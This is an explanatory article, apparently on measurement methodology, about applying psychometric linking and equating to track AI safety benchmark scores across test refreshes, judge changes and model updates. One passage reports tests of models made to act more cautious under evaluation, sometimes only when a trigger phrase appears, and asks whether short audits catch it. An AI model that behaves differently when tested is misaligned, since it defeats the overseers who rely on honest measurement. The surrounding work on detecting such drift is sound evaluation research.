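The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), run by the OECD, tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science every few years. Changes in a country's results get news coverage, so the OECD publishes how much uncertainty comes from changing the test.

PISA set the average of OECD countries at 500 and the standard deviation at 100 when each subject was first the main focus. OECD's *The construction of reporting scales and of indices* explains how the 2022 round stayed on that scale. The test reused questions from earlier rounds, called trend items, including 74 of the 234 mathematics questions. The analysts first fixed the trend items at their 2018 difficulties and discriminations and estimated the values for the new questions freely. They then released some of the fixed values where they fitted students' answers badly. The OECD's link error, in score points,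 summarises how far item properties differ between one calibration and the next, with zero meaning a perfect match.

The OECD changed how it calculates the link error in 2015. The older method resembled the formula above, with item shifts divided by the square root of the number of items. The new method compares countries' results from an earlier round under the original and new calibrations. Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2024), in *An examination of the linking error currently used in PISA*, compared the two methods and found that the new measure doesn't generalise the old one. A smaller link error after 2015 therefore doesn't prove that the links improved.

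OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023) set a target of 6,300 students for countries using the computer-based test. Samples this large keep sampling error small, so the link is a substantial part of the uncertainty in a trend. Suppose a country's average has a standard error of 3 points in each round and falls by 9 points. Without linking error, the standard error of the change is 4.2 points, and the fall is statistically significant at 2.1 standard errors. A linking error of 2 points raises the standard error to 4.7 points, and the fall is then 1.9 standard errors, just short of significance.

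Averaging over many countries reduces the sampling error but not the linking error, because every country uses the same link. OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that the average across 35 OECD countries fell by about 14 points in reading and 9 in mathematics between 2022 and 2025, while science didn't change. If sampling error were negligible, those falls would be statistically significant unless the linking error exceeded 7.1 points in reading or 4.6 in mathematics. A fall of 9 points is also sizeable in practice, since the OECD estimates that students gain about 20 points in a year of schooling at age 15.

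The Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025*, the national report for Scotland, explains that trend comparisons include linking error because each round changes some of the content, frameworks or delivery methods. Safety reports could include a similar sentence next to any comparison with an earlier card.

### When the conditions change: the 1986 reading scores

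A linking error calculated from the spread of anchor shifts may not reflect a change that affects every item in the same way. This happened in the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US government survey of what pupils know. Average reading scores for 9-year-olds and 17-year-olds fell so sharply between 1984 and 1986 that ETS, the testing organisation that ran the survey, doubted the result, because a whole country's reading skills rarely change that much in two years.

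Many of the reading questions were the same in 1984 and 1986, but ETS had rearranged the booklets, so the questions appeared in a different order, next to questions on other subjects, and with different time limits. In 1988 ETS ran an experiment in which random groups of pupils took the reading questions under either the 1984 or the 1986 arrangements. Because the groups were equivalent, any difference between their results came from the arrangements, which explained a substantial part of the fall. The survey's long-term reading trend now has no result for 1986.

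The items hadn't changed, so a check for altered wording would have found nothing. If all of them became harder by a similar amount, their shifts would agree, and the formula would have given a small linking error even though the trend was badly wrong. A safety team runs the same risk when it keeps its anchor prompts but changes the system prompt, the grader or the number of prompts in a conversation. It can repeat ETS's experiment with little effort by running one frozen model snapshot under the old and new conditions.

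### METR's move to a new set of tasks

METR did something similar in January 2026, when it replaced version 1.0 of its time horizons (the task lengths that models complete half the time) with version 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also switched from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute.

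METR ran three models on the new tasks under both kinds of software. The horizons were 6 and 5 minutes for GPT-4o, 56 and 57 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 116 and 119 for o3, so the software made little difference. The differences were larger on the old tasks, where GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria, possibly because its prompts and tools suited them. METR concluded that the software explained a relatively small share of the changes in its estimates, and new tasks and chance explained most of the rest.

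It re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available. Its published comparison has estimates from both versions for these seven:

| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
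| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The oldest models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose, widening the gap between them. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times that of the March 2023 GPT-4 on the old version and 61 times on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks likely come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it describes as a natural consequence of updating the pool without rigid selection criteria.

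METR notes that the new estimates mostly lie within the old confidence intervals, but this is less reassuring than it sounds, as METR partly acknowledges. The intervals show how much an estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks. The two versions share most of their tasks, so their estimates should have agreed more closely than the intervals suggest. GPT-5's old interval, 68 to 281 minutes, was wide enough to contain almost any plausible revision.

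### Costa's audit

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tested whether the move from 1.0 to 1.1 could be treated as a simple shift. In an audit of public evidence up to 12 August 2026, he took seven systems measured on both versions and fitted a straight line through the logarithms of their horizons:

$$\log_2(\text{new})=\alpha+\beta\,\log_2(\text{old})$$

If β is 1, the new version multiplies every horizon by the same amount, so a developer could correct for it with one number, as in mean equating. Costa estimated β at 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that value, a twofold difference between two models' horizons on the old version becomes a 2.3-fold difference on the new one. A trend that doubled every 165 days on the old version would double about every 137 days on the new one. METR's own estimate of the doubling time since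 2023 on version 1.1 was 131 days, from a slightly different set of models.

The interval only just excludes 1, and seven systems is a small sample. Costa calculates that a study like this had a 63% chance of detecting a slope as far from 1 as the one he found, and that the chance reaches 80% only when the slope differs from 1 by about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 common systems with the same noise and spread of scores. A wider spread of old scores would reduce that number, so it helps to include models from both ends of the scale when choosing them for a link.

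Costa also used ordinary least squares, which treats the old horizons as if they contained no error. Error in the old values usually flattens a fitted line, which would make the true slope steeper than 1.206. But the two versions share tasks and therefore some of their errors, so the direction of the bias isn't certain. He says a method that allows for error in both versions would be preferable.

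The slope also depends heavily on the two GPT-4 versions. Costa got slopes between 1.126 and 1.275 by leaving out one system at a time, but that check always keeps at least one GPT-4 version at the low end of the line. The same kind of fit to the seven models in METR's table gives a slope of 1.26, so Costa's inputs may have differed a little. Without both GPT-4 versions, the slope is 1.03, with an interval that includes both 0.6 and 1.4. The evidence for a stretched scale therefore comes almost entirely from the gap between two models from 2023 and five from 2025. It is still a reason to be careful, because that gap determines the growth trend.

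The estimated slope of a link also depends on the scale used for the scores. Costa compared six systems on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, and found a slope of 0.98 on logits, 1.31 on plain percentages and 1.98 on logarithms of the percentages. An analyst could therefore interpret the same results as a simple shift or as a stretched scale. MMLU-Pro also changes the content and the number of answer options, so the two tests cannot be equated in the strict sense. Costa treats the comparison as a stress test.

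### Setting a threshold for drift

Safety teams often set a threshold for drift, such as "investigate any fall of more than one point". If the form has changed, the threshold should take linking error into account, but simply raising it creates an incentive to measure badly. Suppose teams raise an alarm only when a fall exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A team with five poor anchors would have a large linking error and hardly ever raise an alarm, so it would look safer than a team with 200 good anchors, which would raise alarms over small changes.

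A better rule starts with the largest fall the team is willing to accept and asks whether the measurement can rule out anything larger. Suppose the team decides that a fall of 0.3 logits is too much, which on the spring form would take a snapshot from 90% to about 87%. It has 100 runs of each form and measures a fall of 0.1. The result depends on how many links separate the two forms:

| Links between the forms | Linking error | Standard error of the change | 95% interval for the fall | Can the team rule out a fall of 0.3? |
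|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.08 | −0.06 to 0.26 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.14 | −0.18 to 0.38 | No |

In the first row, the team can't say whether the model got worse, but it can say that any decline is smaller than 0.3 logits. In the second, the same measured fall is compatible with either an improvement or an unacceptable decline. In that case, the team should report that the test was inconclusive and decide on the release as if the test hadn't been run. More runs wouldn't change the second row much, because they can't bring the standard error below 0.13.

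The team can narrow the interval by adding anchors or linking directly to an older form. If the old snapshot still runs, the team can test both snapshots on the new form, which removes the linking error. It can also compare the product's change with the change in a few frozen open-weight models that took the old form and now take the new one. Those models can't have drifted, so if they also appear to fall by 0.1 logits, the link is the likely cause.

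A team has to set the threshold, the number of anchors and the method for estimating the linking error before the results arrive. Otherwise, a team that dislikes the results can drop a few anchors, or pick a linking method with a wider interval, until the fall is no longer significant.

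## Whether language models fit the assumptions

Most of the methods described so far come from exams, where thousands of unrelated people answer each question once. A safety team has at best a few dozen models, many from the same developers, and wants to follow one product over time. These differences affect how well the team can estimate item properties, whether one trait level can describe a model, and whether a score conversion estimated on some models holds for others.

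### Few models, many of them related

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had at most 192 models, whereas thousands of people answer each SAT question. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable the estimates are with so few models. They took item properties and capability distributions from six language-model benchmarks, simulated responses under three common item response models, and checked how well four estimation methods recovered the true values. The methods were marginal maximum likelihood (the usual choice for exams), Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference (a faster approximation) and a neural network. Across 18,000 simulated conditions, the classical methods sometimes became too slow to use on large benchmarks. The methods that scaled could give unreliable item properties and rankings when the set of models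 was small or its abilities weren't normally distributed.

A safety pool of a few hundred prompts is small enough that speed shouldn't be a problem. Problems with the sample of models are harder to fix, because the number of language models is limited and their abilities tend to cluster.

Related models also provide less information than the same number of independent models. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal behaviour is more stable within model families than across them, even over several generations. If a panel has five models from each of eight developers, and half the variation between models lies between developers, the standard correction for clustered samples divides the 40 models by 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The panel then provides about as much information as 13 independent models. In the roster of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 36 of the 192 models came from Alibaba.

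### An update can move prompts in both directions

In a one-trait item response model, a fall in the trait level lowers the chance of passing every prompt. Real model updates don't follow this pattern. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, ran GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 public benchmark questions, 50 times per question, with identical settings. They counted a question as changed only if its pass rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant.

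| Update | Benchmark | Change in average score (points) | Questions that improved | Questions that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA (knowledge) | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench (following instructions) | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
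| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Chance doesn't explain the mixture. When Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and repeated the analysis, at least 95% of the shuffles produced no changed questions. They also mention an earlier study that fitted a one-trait model to 18 GPT models over time. Its estimated changes all had the same sign within each comparison because the one-trait model can't produce mixed signs.

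Xu and Wu chose these capability benchmarks because the models had room to change on them, so the shares may differ for safety prompts. If safety prompts behave similarly, the choice of anchors matters a lot. Suppose an update raises scores by 40 points on 6.7% of prompts, lowers them by 40 points on 13.3%, and leaves the rest alone. The average score falls by 2.6 points. The changes have a standard deviation of about 18 points across prompts, so a random set of 20 anchors would typically miss the average change by about 4 points, however many times the developer ran them. Roughly one such set in four would show an improvement despite the average fall.

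Screening the anchors can make this worse. A prompt that became easier because the model handles its topic better looks the same as one that leaked. A developer that drops every anchor whose difficulty changed will therefore also remove some of the drift it set out to measure.

The IFBench score fell by 3.9 points under strict grading, but by only 0.04 points under a looser grading of the same responses that ignored differences in surface format. Nearly all the decline came from less exact compliance with formatting. A strict safety grader could make a similar change in formatting habits look like a loss of safety.

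Models with nearly equal totals can also have different strengths. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two models whose totals on a reasoning benchmark differed by seven questions out of 5,761. One was better at ordering adjectives and the other at a type of logic puzzle.

### Safety is more than one trait

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a separate two-parameter model to each of their eight safety benchmarks (5,255 items in all), which gave every model eight trait levels, and then ran a factor analysis (a search for a few underlying quantities that explain the correlations) on the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three after the benchmarks in each group:

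- *Refusal strictness* covers HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, and a third set of harmful requests in unusual literary styles. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, sits at the opposite end.
- *Truthfulness* was almost unrelated to strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.
- *Contextual harm* had a correlation of 0.65 with strictness.

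Trait levels on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89 with each other and correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they can't cleanly decide between two and three factors. A second analysis, which fitted all the items together, also clearly rejected a single factor.

Model updates can make a model more or less strict. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that newer GPT and Claude models gave substantially fewer default refusals than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model gave more.

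Suppose an update makes a product stricter. It now refuses 90% of harmful requests instead of 80%, but it answers only 80% of harmless ones instead of 90%. The change in a combined "safety score" depends on the mix of prompts:

| Share of harmful requests on the form | Before the update | After the update | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 87% | 83% | −4 |
| 50% | 85% | 85% | 0 |
| 70% | 83% | 87% | +4 |

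Correcting for difficulty can't reconcile these rows, because each correctly measures a different mixture of requests. The anchors have the same problem. If they were all harmful requests, the link would make the product look about 0.8 logits safer and apply that gain to the harmless requests too, where the product got worse by the same amount.

Each trait therefore needs its own anchors, link and reported score. Under the assumptions used earlier for linking error, a team needed about 71 anchors to detect a fall of 0.1 logits four times out of five, so it would need over 200 for three traits.

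Reversing the scores on the opposed benchmark makes the average more consistent, but turns it into a good measure of strictness, on which a model that refused everything would rank first. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed OR-Bench-Hard and combined it with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, 25 adaptively chosen items recovered the ranking on the combined score with a correlation of 0.96, up from 0.79.

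### How finely to divide the traits

Evidence suggests that refusing harmful requests, taken alone, is close to one trait. Zhang and colleagues ran a factor analysis on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in ten languages. The first factor was 7.4 times as large as the second, well above the ratio of 3 that they required before fitting a single-trait model. On a second dataset, XSafety, the ratio was 3.3, which they call borderline. Their 61 configurations came from only 16 base models, so the effective sample was smaller than 61.

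Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, reached a different conclusion about HarmBench. They analysed 81 language models on 398 of its prompts, hid a fifth of the responses, and compared how well different item response models predicted the hidden ones. The last column below converts each item response model's prediction error into the probability it typically gave to the actual response.

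| Item response model | Prediction error (log-loss) | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| One trait | 0.470 | 63% |
| One trait, with a floor | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two traits, found from the data | 0.287 | 75% |
| Three traits, by type of prompt | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven traits, by subject of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

The three types are direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Models with several traits predicted better than a one-trait model, but adding a floor to the one-trait model closed more than two thirds of the gap. The exact number of traits is uncertain because Stewart and colleagues used variational inference with 81 language models, which is close to the conditions Jiang and colleagues warn about.

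The copyright prompts probably cause part of the disagreement. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) fitted a multi-trait model to 100 open-weight models on 16 benchmarks, without labelling which benchmarks were for safety, and found two main traits, safety and general reasoning. HarmBench's direct and contextual prompts aligned with safety, but its copyright prompts aligned much less with it. BBQ, a test of social bias often counted as a safety benchmark, correlated at 0.85 with reasoning. A form that includes BBQ questions could therefore show a rise in "safety" when a model gets better at reasoning.

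Ai2 notes that the traits depend on which benchmarks go into the analysis, and all the models it analyzed date from March 2025 or earlier. A safety team should choose traits based on what it needs to know, then check on current models whether the prompts for each trait behave as a group. There is good evidence for scoring direct harmful requests, over-refusal and truthfulness separately. There is much less evidence for splitting refusal further by subject of harm, since seven traits predicted HarmBench results barely better than three.

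### Checking for drift with 40 prompts

A short test may be too imprecise to detect a model update, even if it measures the right traits. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues propose a quick check in which an auditor gives a model 40 items and re-estimates its trait level. The check raises an alarm if the new estimate differs from the old one by more than the smallest gap that 40 items can resolve at that level.

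They tested the check by instructing models to be as cautious as possible, as a model might to look safer in a test than it is in use. Caution on every prompt raised trait levels by a median of 1.69 logits, and the check flagged 84% of those runs. When the models were cautious only in their weakest category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared, the shift was 0.24 to 0.35 logits.

Those smaller shifts are closer to what an ordinary update produces, and 40 items can't reliably detect them. Forty Rasch prompts at exactly the model's level give a standard error of 0.32 logits, so the difference between two occasions has a standard error of 0.45. That difference has to reach almost 0.9 to be statistically significant. Even with a discrimination of 2 on every prompt, it would have to reach about 0.45, whereas the fall in the running example is 0.1.

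The check separated 99.5% of the 8,911 pairs of models on at least one of the eight benchmarks. But 24 of the 41 pairs it couldn't separate were snapshots or size variants from the same developer, which are the kind of models a drift test has to compare. The 41 pairs still differed on a median of 1,052 individual items.

Item-by-item comparison is therefore better at detecting changes. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one endpoint's results on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items had changed over two months, compared with about 2.0% expected from chance. Such changes can matter for safety. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

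An item-by-item comparison needs the same prompts on both occasions. The developer can use retired prompts as long as they treat a difference in results as a reason to investigate, since a leak of the prompts could also cause it. The number of items with changed results doesn't show whether the model became safer.

### Developers and languages

A link also assumes population invariance, which differential item functioning (DIF) can break. Stewart and colleagues looked for DIF on HarmBench between 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. They matched the models on overall refusal and used 5,000 simulated datasets without DIF to set the cutoff for flagging a prompt. They flagged a few prompts as favouring one developer, but the flags largely disappeared when they matched models on the relevant type of prompt or harm instead of overall refusal.

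At least some of the apparent difference between developers came from combining several traits into one score, so scoring the traits separately would also help with invariance. But one group had only 11 models, so the test could easily miss moderate differential item functioning (DIF).

A much larger study, Zheng and Yang's (2026) *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, concerns capabilities and uses responses from thousands of open models in five families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi) to five benchmarks. Zheng and Yang split the accounts that had uploaded the models into two halves. They used models from one half to find the 50% of items with the least DIF between families, then rescored models from the other half on only those items, keeping the mix of topics and difficulty the same.

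Overall rankings hardly changed, with rank correlations from 0.90 to 0.95. But on four of the five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the pairs of models from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other swapped places. With random subsets of the same length, 11% to 25% did. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, such pairs swapped no more often than with random subsets. Zheng and Yang found no family that gained consistently, so there is no fixed adjustment to apply to every Llama model, for example.

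One point is also the size of the fall in the running example. A developer comparing its product with a competitor's should expect the choice of prompts to affect which scores higher when the gap is that small. Comparisons within a model family were more stable. In the four affected benchmarks, the excess over random subsets was about 10 points for pairs from the same family and 17 to 29 points for pairs from different families. This is mildly encouraging for measuring drift, where both snapshots come from one developer.

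Translation disturbs items more. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested just over 100 models on school mathematics problems in 11 languages and on Global MMLU, a translated knowledge test, in seven. For each language they linked the difficulties to English through the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking was most stable across languages. They then tested the other items for DIF:

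| Benchmark | Items with significant DIF, average | Range across languages | Average shift in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 48.3% | 34–63% | 1.14 logits |
| Global MMLU | 31.8% | 21–69% | 1.50 logits |

A shift of 1.14 logits would move a pass rate from 50% to 76%. Some of the average shift is estimation error, because each difficulty was estimated from about 100 answers. The models also all had fewer than 20 billion parameters. Still, a translated prompt is best treated as a new item and calibrated separately.

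Dhar and colleagues also found that item difficulty carried over between languages much better than discrimination. On the mathematics problems, agreement across languages about the order of the items was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This is another reason for a team with a small panel to link test versions using item difficulties alone.

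In safety data, even the direction of the language effect varies between developers. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT models were often easiest to jailbreak in Swahili or Javanese. Grok's non-reasoning configurations gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of prompts in English and 18.8% in Bengali. If a developer translated some English prompts into other languages, the form would become harder for one model family and easier for another, and no single score conversion would be right for both.

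### How far the assumptions can be repaired

Exam programmes don't expect perfect invariance either, so they measure how far a link departs from it. von Davier and Liu (2006), in *Population Invariance of Test Equating and Linking*, collected studies from five American exam programmes that apply a statistic by Dorans and Holland, the root mean square difference:

$$\text{RMSD}(x)=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j\big[e_j(x)-e(x)\big]^2}}{\sigma_Y}$$

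Here e(x) is the old-form score that matches a score of x using everyone's data, e_j(x) is the match using only group j's data, w_j is that group's weight, and σ_Y is the standard deviation of old-form scores. Averaging the squared differences over all scores before taking the square root gives one number for the whole form.

In the earlier case, the autumn form is three points harder for one developer's models and one point easier for another's. With equal weights, the common conversion adds one point, which differs by two points from each group's own conversion. The RMSD is 2 score points, or 0.2 if old-form scores have a standard deviation of 10. Two points is twice the drift in the running example, so the common conversion is too crude to measure that drift.

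A safety team can calculate this by giving both forms to a reference panel of models, but it may miss small differences if each developer has only a few models on the panel. If each developer contributes ten models and each conversion has a standard error of 1 point, chance alone produces an RMSD of about 0.7 points. The team could notice a four-point gap between developers but would probably miss a one-point gap. It should also give the most attention to the group closest to its own product, because the average over all developers may not fit any single developer.

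Equating can partly accommodate item-specific change, because a link requires invariance only in aggregate, provided the anchors represent the form. The team then has to define drift as the average change over a specified population of prompts, instead of as movement along one trait. If the anchors are a random sample from that population, the team can estimate this average from them, and the linking error accounts for the variation between prompts. A release rule can use the average, but the team also has to report how many prompts got better and how many got worse to catch a serious decline on a minority of them.

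Repeated sampling makes that second report possible. With 50 runs, the standard error of a prompt's pass rate is at most 7 percentage points. Xu and Wu cite an earlier study of small open models in which comparing single answers missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed and flagged 25% of those that hadn't. Repeated sampling also helps reveal the structure of a test. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues with one true underlying trait, the main component explained 24% of the variance with one answer per prompt, 73% with ten and over 85% with thirty. A study that collects one answer per prompt may therefore underestimate the strength of a common trait.

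Repetition doesn't add models, however, so estimates of discrimination and DIF stay weak. Priors help only partly. Even with them, the best AdvBench items lost about a third of their apparent discrimination on a second set of models.

The hardest assumption to repair is that a panel's difficulties apply to an updated product that no panel member resembles. The team can test this only by running the product. If the team kept the previous snapshot, it can run both snapshots on the new form and compare them on each trait, without using the panel's difficulties. Otherwise, it can check whether the new snapshot's pass rates on individual prompts follow the curves from the panel. If the snapshot fails many prompts that were easy for the panel and passes many that were hard, its trait level is a poor summary of its behaviour, and the team shouldn't convert that level into a score on the old form.

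## Rotating a safety test pool, step by step

Most safety benchmarks seem to get little maintenance after publication. Solanke (2026) catalogued 195 of them in *AISafetyBenchExplorer* and found that 137 had stale code repositories. AILuminate, a chatbot safety benchmark, is an exception. MLCommons, the nonprofit industry consortium that runs it, treats it more like an exam, with a secret set of prompts and official grades.

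### How AILuminate manages its prompts

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version of the benchmark, which has 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime and privacy. MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 at random from the same group of prompts. Developers can practise on one set, while MLCommons keeps the other secret for official grading. MLCommons also holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set.

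In April 2026, MLCommons announced a Continuous Prompt Stewardship System, which will replace prompts when measurements show that they no longer work well. Warning signs include falling discrimination, ceiling effects and prompts whose results have become correlated. MLCommons plans to base these measurements on item response theory. After each change, it will recheck the balance of hazards, difficulty and language, and use any gaps to specify the next batch of prompts.

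MLCommons promised a technical paper and said it would build the first parts of the system during 2026. As of early December, it doesn't appear to have published the paper or announced a rotation. The announcement also didn't explain how MLCommons would link scores from before and after a rotation.

MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* ties every official score to one release version, and its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow comparisons only between results from the same version and language. Developers must also label results from retired versions as obsolete. These rules prevent misleading comparisons, but they also prevent developers from using official results to measure drift across a rotation.

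Random assignment made the first two sets about equally hard, as it did for the Army Alpha forms. That won't work for future rotations, because MLCommons plans to take prompts from volunteers and the public as well as hired specialists, and some of the new prompts will replace ones that had become too easy.

AILuminate's grades do correct for difficulty to some extent, because they depend on the ratio of a product's unsafe-response rate to that of a reference system, which is in effect a panel with one member. A ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 earns a "Good", and a ratio from 1.5 up to 3 earns a "Fair". Suppose a product gives unsafe responses to 1.5% of prompts and the reference system to 2%, for a ratio of 0.75. If harder prompts double both rates, the ratio stays the same and the product keeps its "Good".

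But the reference system can change. Ghosh and colleagues define it using the two safest openly available models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and they expect the reference system to improve over time. If a better one gives unsafe responses to only 0.9% of prompts, the same product has a ratio of 1.67 and drops to "Fair" without having changed. So the grade, like a leaderboard rank, can't show whether the product itself has become less safe.

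MLCommons' benchmark for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) shows how comparisons between releases can mislead. It measures how many percentage points a model's safe-response rate drops under attack. The average drop was 19.8 points in version 0.5 and 7.6 in version 1.0. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) warns that the smaller drop isn't direct evidence of safer models, because the models, prompts, attacks and judges all differed.

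### A procedure for one refresh

A team that wants to follow one product across a refresh can combine the methods from exams and language-model testing as follows.

1. Fix the trait, the content specification and the scoring rule. The specification sets how many prompts cover each hazard, format and language. The scoring rule covers the judge's exact version, its instructions and the line between safe and unsafe. Before seeing any results, the team also writes down the largest fall it will accept, the cutoff for dropping anchors and its main linking method.

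2. Write new prompts to the specification and pretest them on a reference panel. The team should hold its own copies of the panel models. Maple and colleagues lost two of their ten chosen models when a hosting provider changed its service. They also discovered after testing that one model in the study had helped to generate some of the prompts, so the team should keep a list of models used for writing and exclude them from the panel. It should calibrate on different runs from those it used to choose prompts, because a prompt that looked hard in a few runs will usually look easier in the next few.

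3. Build the form, and choose a set of anchors that follows the same specification. Some anchors should be prompts from earlier forms, and others should be sealed prompts that only the panel ever answers.

4. Check whether the judge or the scoring rule has changed since the last round. If so, rescore the archived answers from both the product and the panel, and recalibrate the old form before linking anything.

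5. Run the new snapshot on the new form several times. Run any archived snapshot on the same form with the same settings.

6. Compare each anchor's old and new difficulty and drop those beyond the cutoff. Check that the remaining anchors still follow the specification.

7. Link the forms by two methods that use different data, such as the remaining anchors and a few frozen models that took both forms. Two formulas applied to the same anchors aren't enough, because a leak would distort both.

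8. Compute the linking error, counting prompts from the same template as one, and include it in the standard error of the change.

9. Give one of three verdicts. "Drift" means that the 95% interval for the change excludes zero. "No detectable drift" means that the interval includes zero and rules out a change larger than the accepted limit. "Cannot tell" means that the interval includes both zero and changes beyond the limit.

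10. Publish the raw scores, the equated scores, the conversion between them, the linking error and the number of anchors dropped. Include the judge's version, because Solanke found that identical metric names often hide different judges and ways of combining results. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of 210 safety benchmarks rely on simple pass or fail rates, typically without confidence intervals.

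The team should also monitor prompts between refreshes. *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)* (2026), which describes a monitoring system for AI-driven exams, recommends tracking each item's difficulty, discrimination, fit and age. One of its tools is CUSUM, a running total of small deviations. If an anchor tests 0.3 logits easier than its calibrated value every month, and the team subtracts 0.1 each month to allow for chance, the total grows by 0.2 a month. It reaches an alarm level of 1.0 after five months, even if no single month looked unusual.

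### When the judge changes

A new judge affects every item at once, as the rearranged booklets did in the 1986 reading survey, so the anchors can't reveal its effect. Ghosh and colleagues named judge error as the largest source of error they had observed in AILuminate.

Correcting scores with a formula based on the new judge's measured error rates is risky, because those rates can differ from one set of responses to another. Against human labels, Maple and colleagues' judge passed 16.4% of unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of the benchmark's responses, however safe the models were. It flagged 18.65% under attack, so its error rates on the benchmark must have differed from those on the human-labelled set.

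Patel and colleagues publish an adjustment for each judge alongside their item properties. A single adjustment per judge works if one judge is stricter than another by the same amount on every prompt. Rescoring the archived answers doesn't require that assumption.

Under MLCommons' current scoring standard, some scoring changes don't require running the judge again. The judge gives each response two ratings from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. A separate rule turns the ratings into a verdict, which for most hazards is "unsafe" if either rating is 2. If MLCommons later decided that a 1 for practical help was also unsafe, it could recalculate old verdicts from the stored ratings.

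If the old answers are gone but the old judge still runs, the team can score the new answers with both judges and compare the old judge's scores with those from the previous round. If the old judge is gone too, the team can't link the new scores to the previous round's.

### A worked refresh with invented numbers

Suppose a team tests how safely its chatbot responds to direct harmful requests and will accept a fall in safety of at most 0.3 logits. In spring, the team ran a snapshot of the chatbot 20 times on a 400-prompt form. For autumn, it writes 400 new prompts and calibrates them on 40 current open-weight models. It also runs those models on 100 anchor prompts, of which 60 come from earlier forms and 40 are sealed. The anchors come from 50 templates, with two prompts from each, and don't count towards the score.

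The team has also switched to a stricter judge. The spring snapshot originally scored 92%, but the same answers score 89.8% under the new judge, which corresponds to a θ of 0.20. Without rescoring, the change of judge alone would have looked like a fall of nearly 0.3 logits.

The autumn snapshot scores 81.7% on the new form, which puts it at −0.50 on the autumn scale. Twelve older anchors have become much easier, with robust z values above the cutoff of 3 the team set in advance. Ten of them appear on a public website. None of the sealed anchors shifted past the cutoff.

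The table shows the change the team would report using each method. B is the constant that converts the autumn scale to the spring scale.

| Method | B | Autumn θ on the spring scale | Change since spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 anchors | 0.61 | 0.11 | −0.09 |
| 88 anchors after screening | 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| Ten frozen models that took both forms | 0.41 | −0.09 | −0.29 |
| Spring snapshot rerun on the autumn form | not needed | not needed | −0.22 |

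The team chose the screened anchors as its main method in step 1. The 88 anchors come from 44 templates, and their shifts have a standard deviation of 0.35, so the linking error is 0.35/√44 = 0.053. With standard errors of 0.038 and 0.030 for the two snapshots, the standard error of the change is

$$\sqrt{0.038^2+0.030^2+0.053^2}=0.072$$

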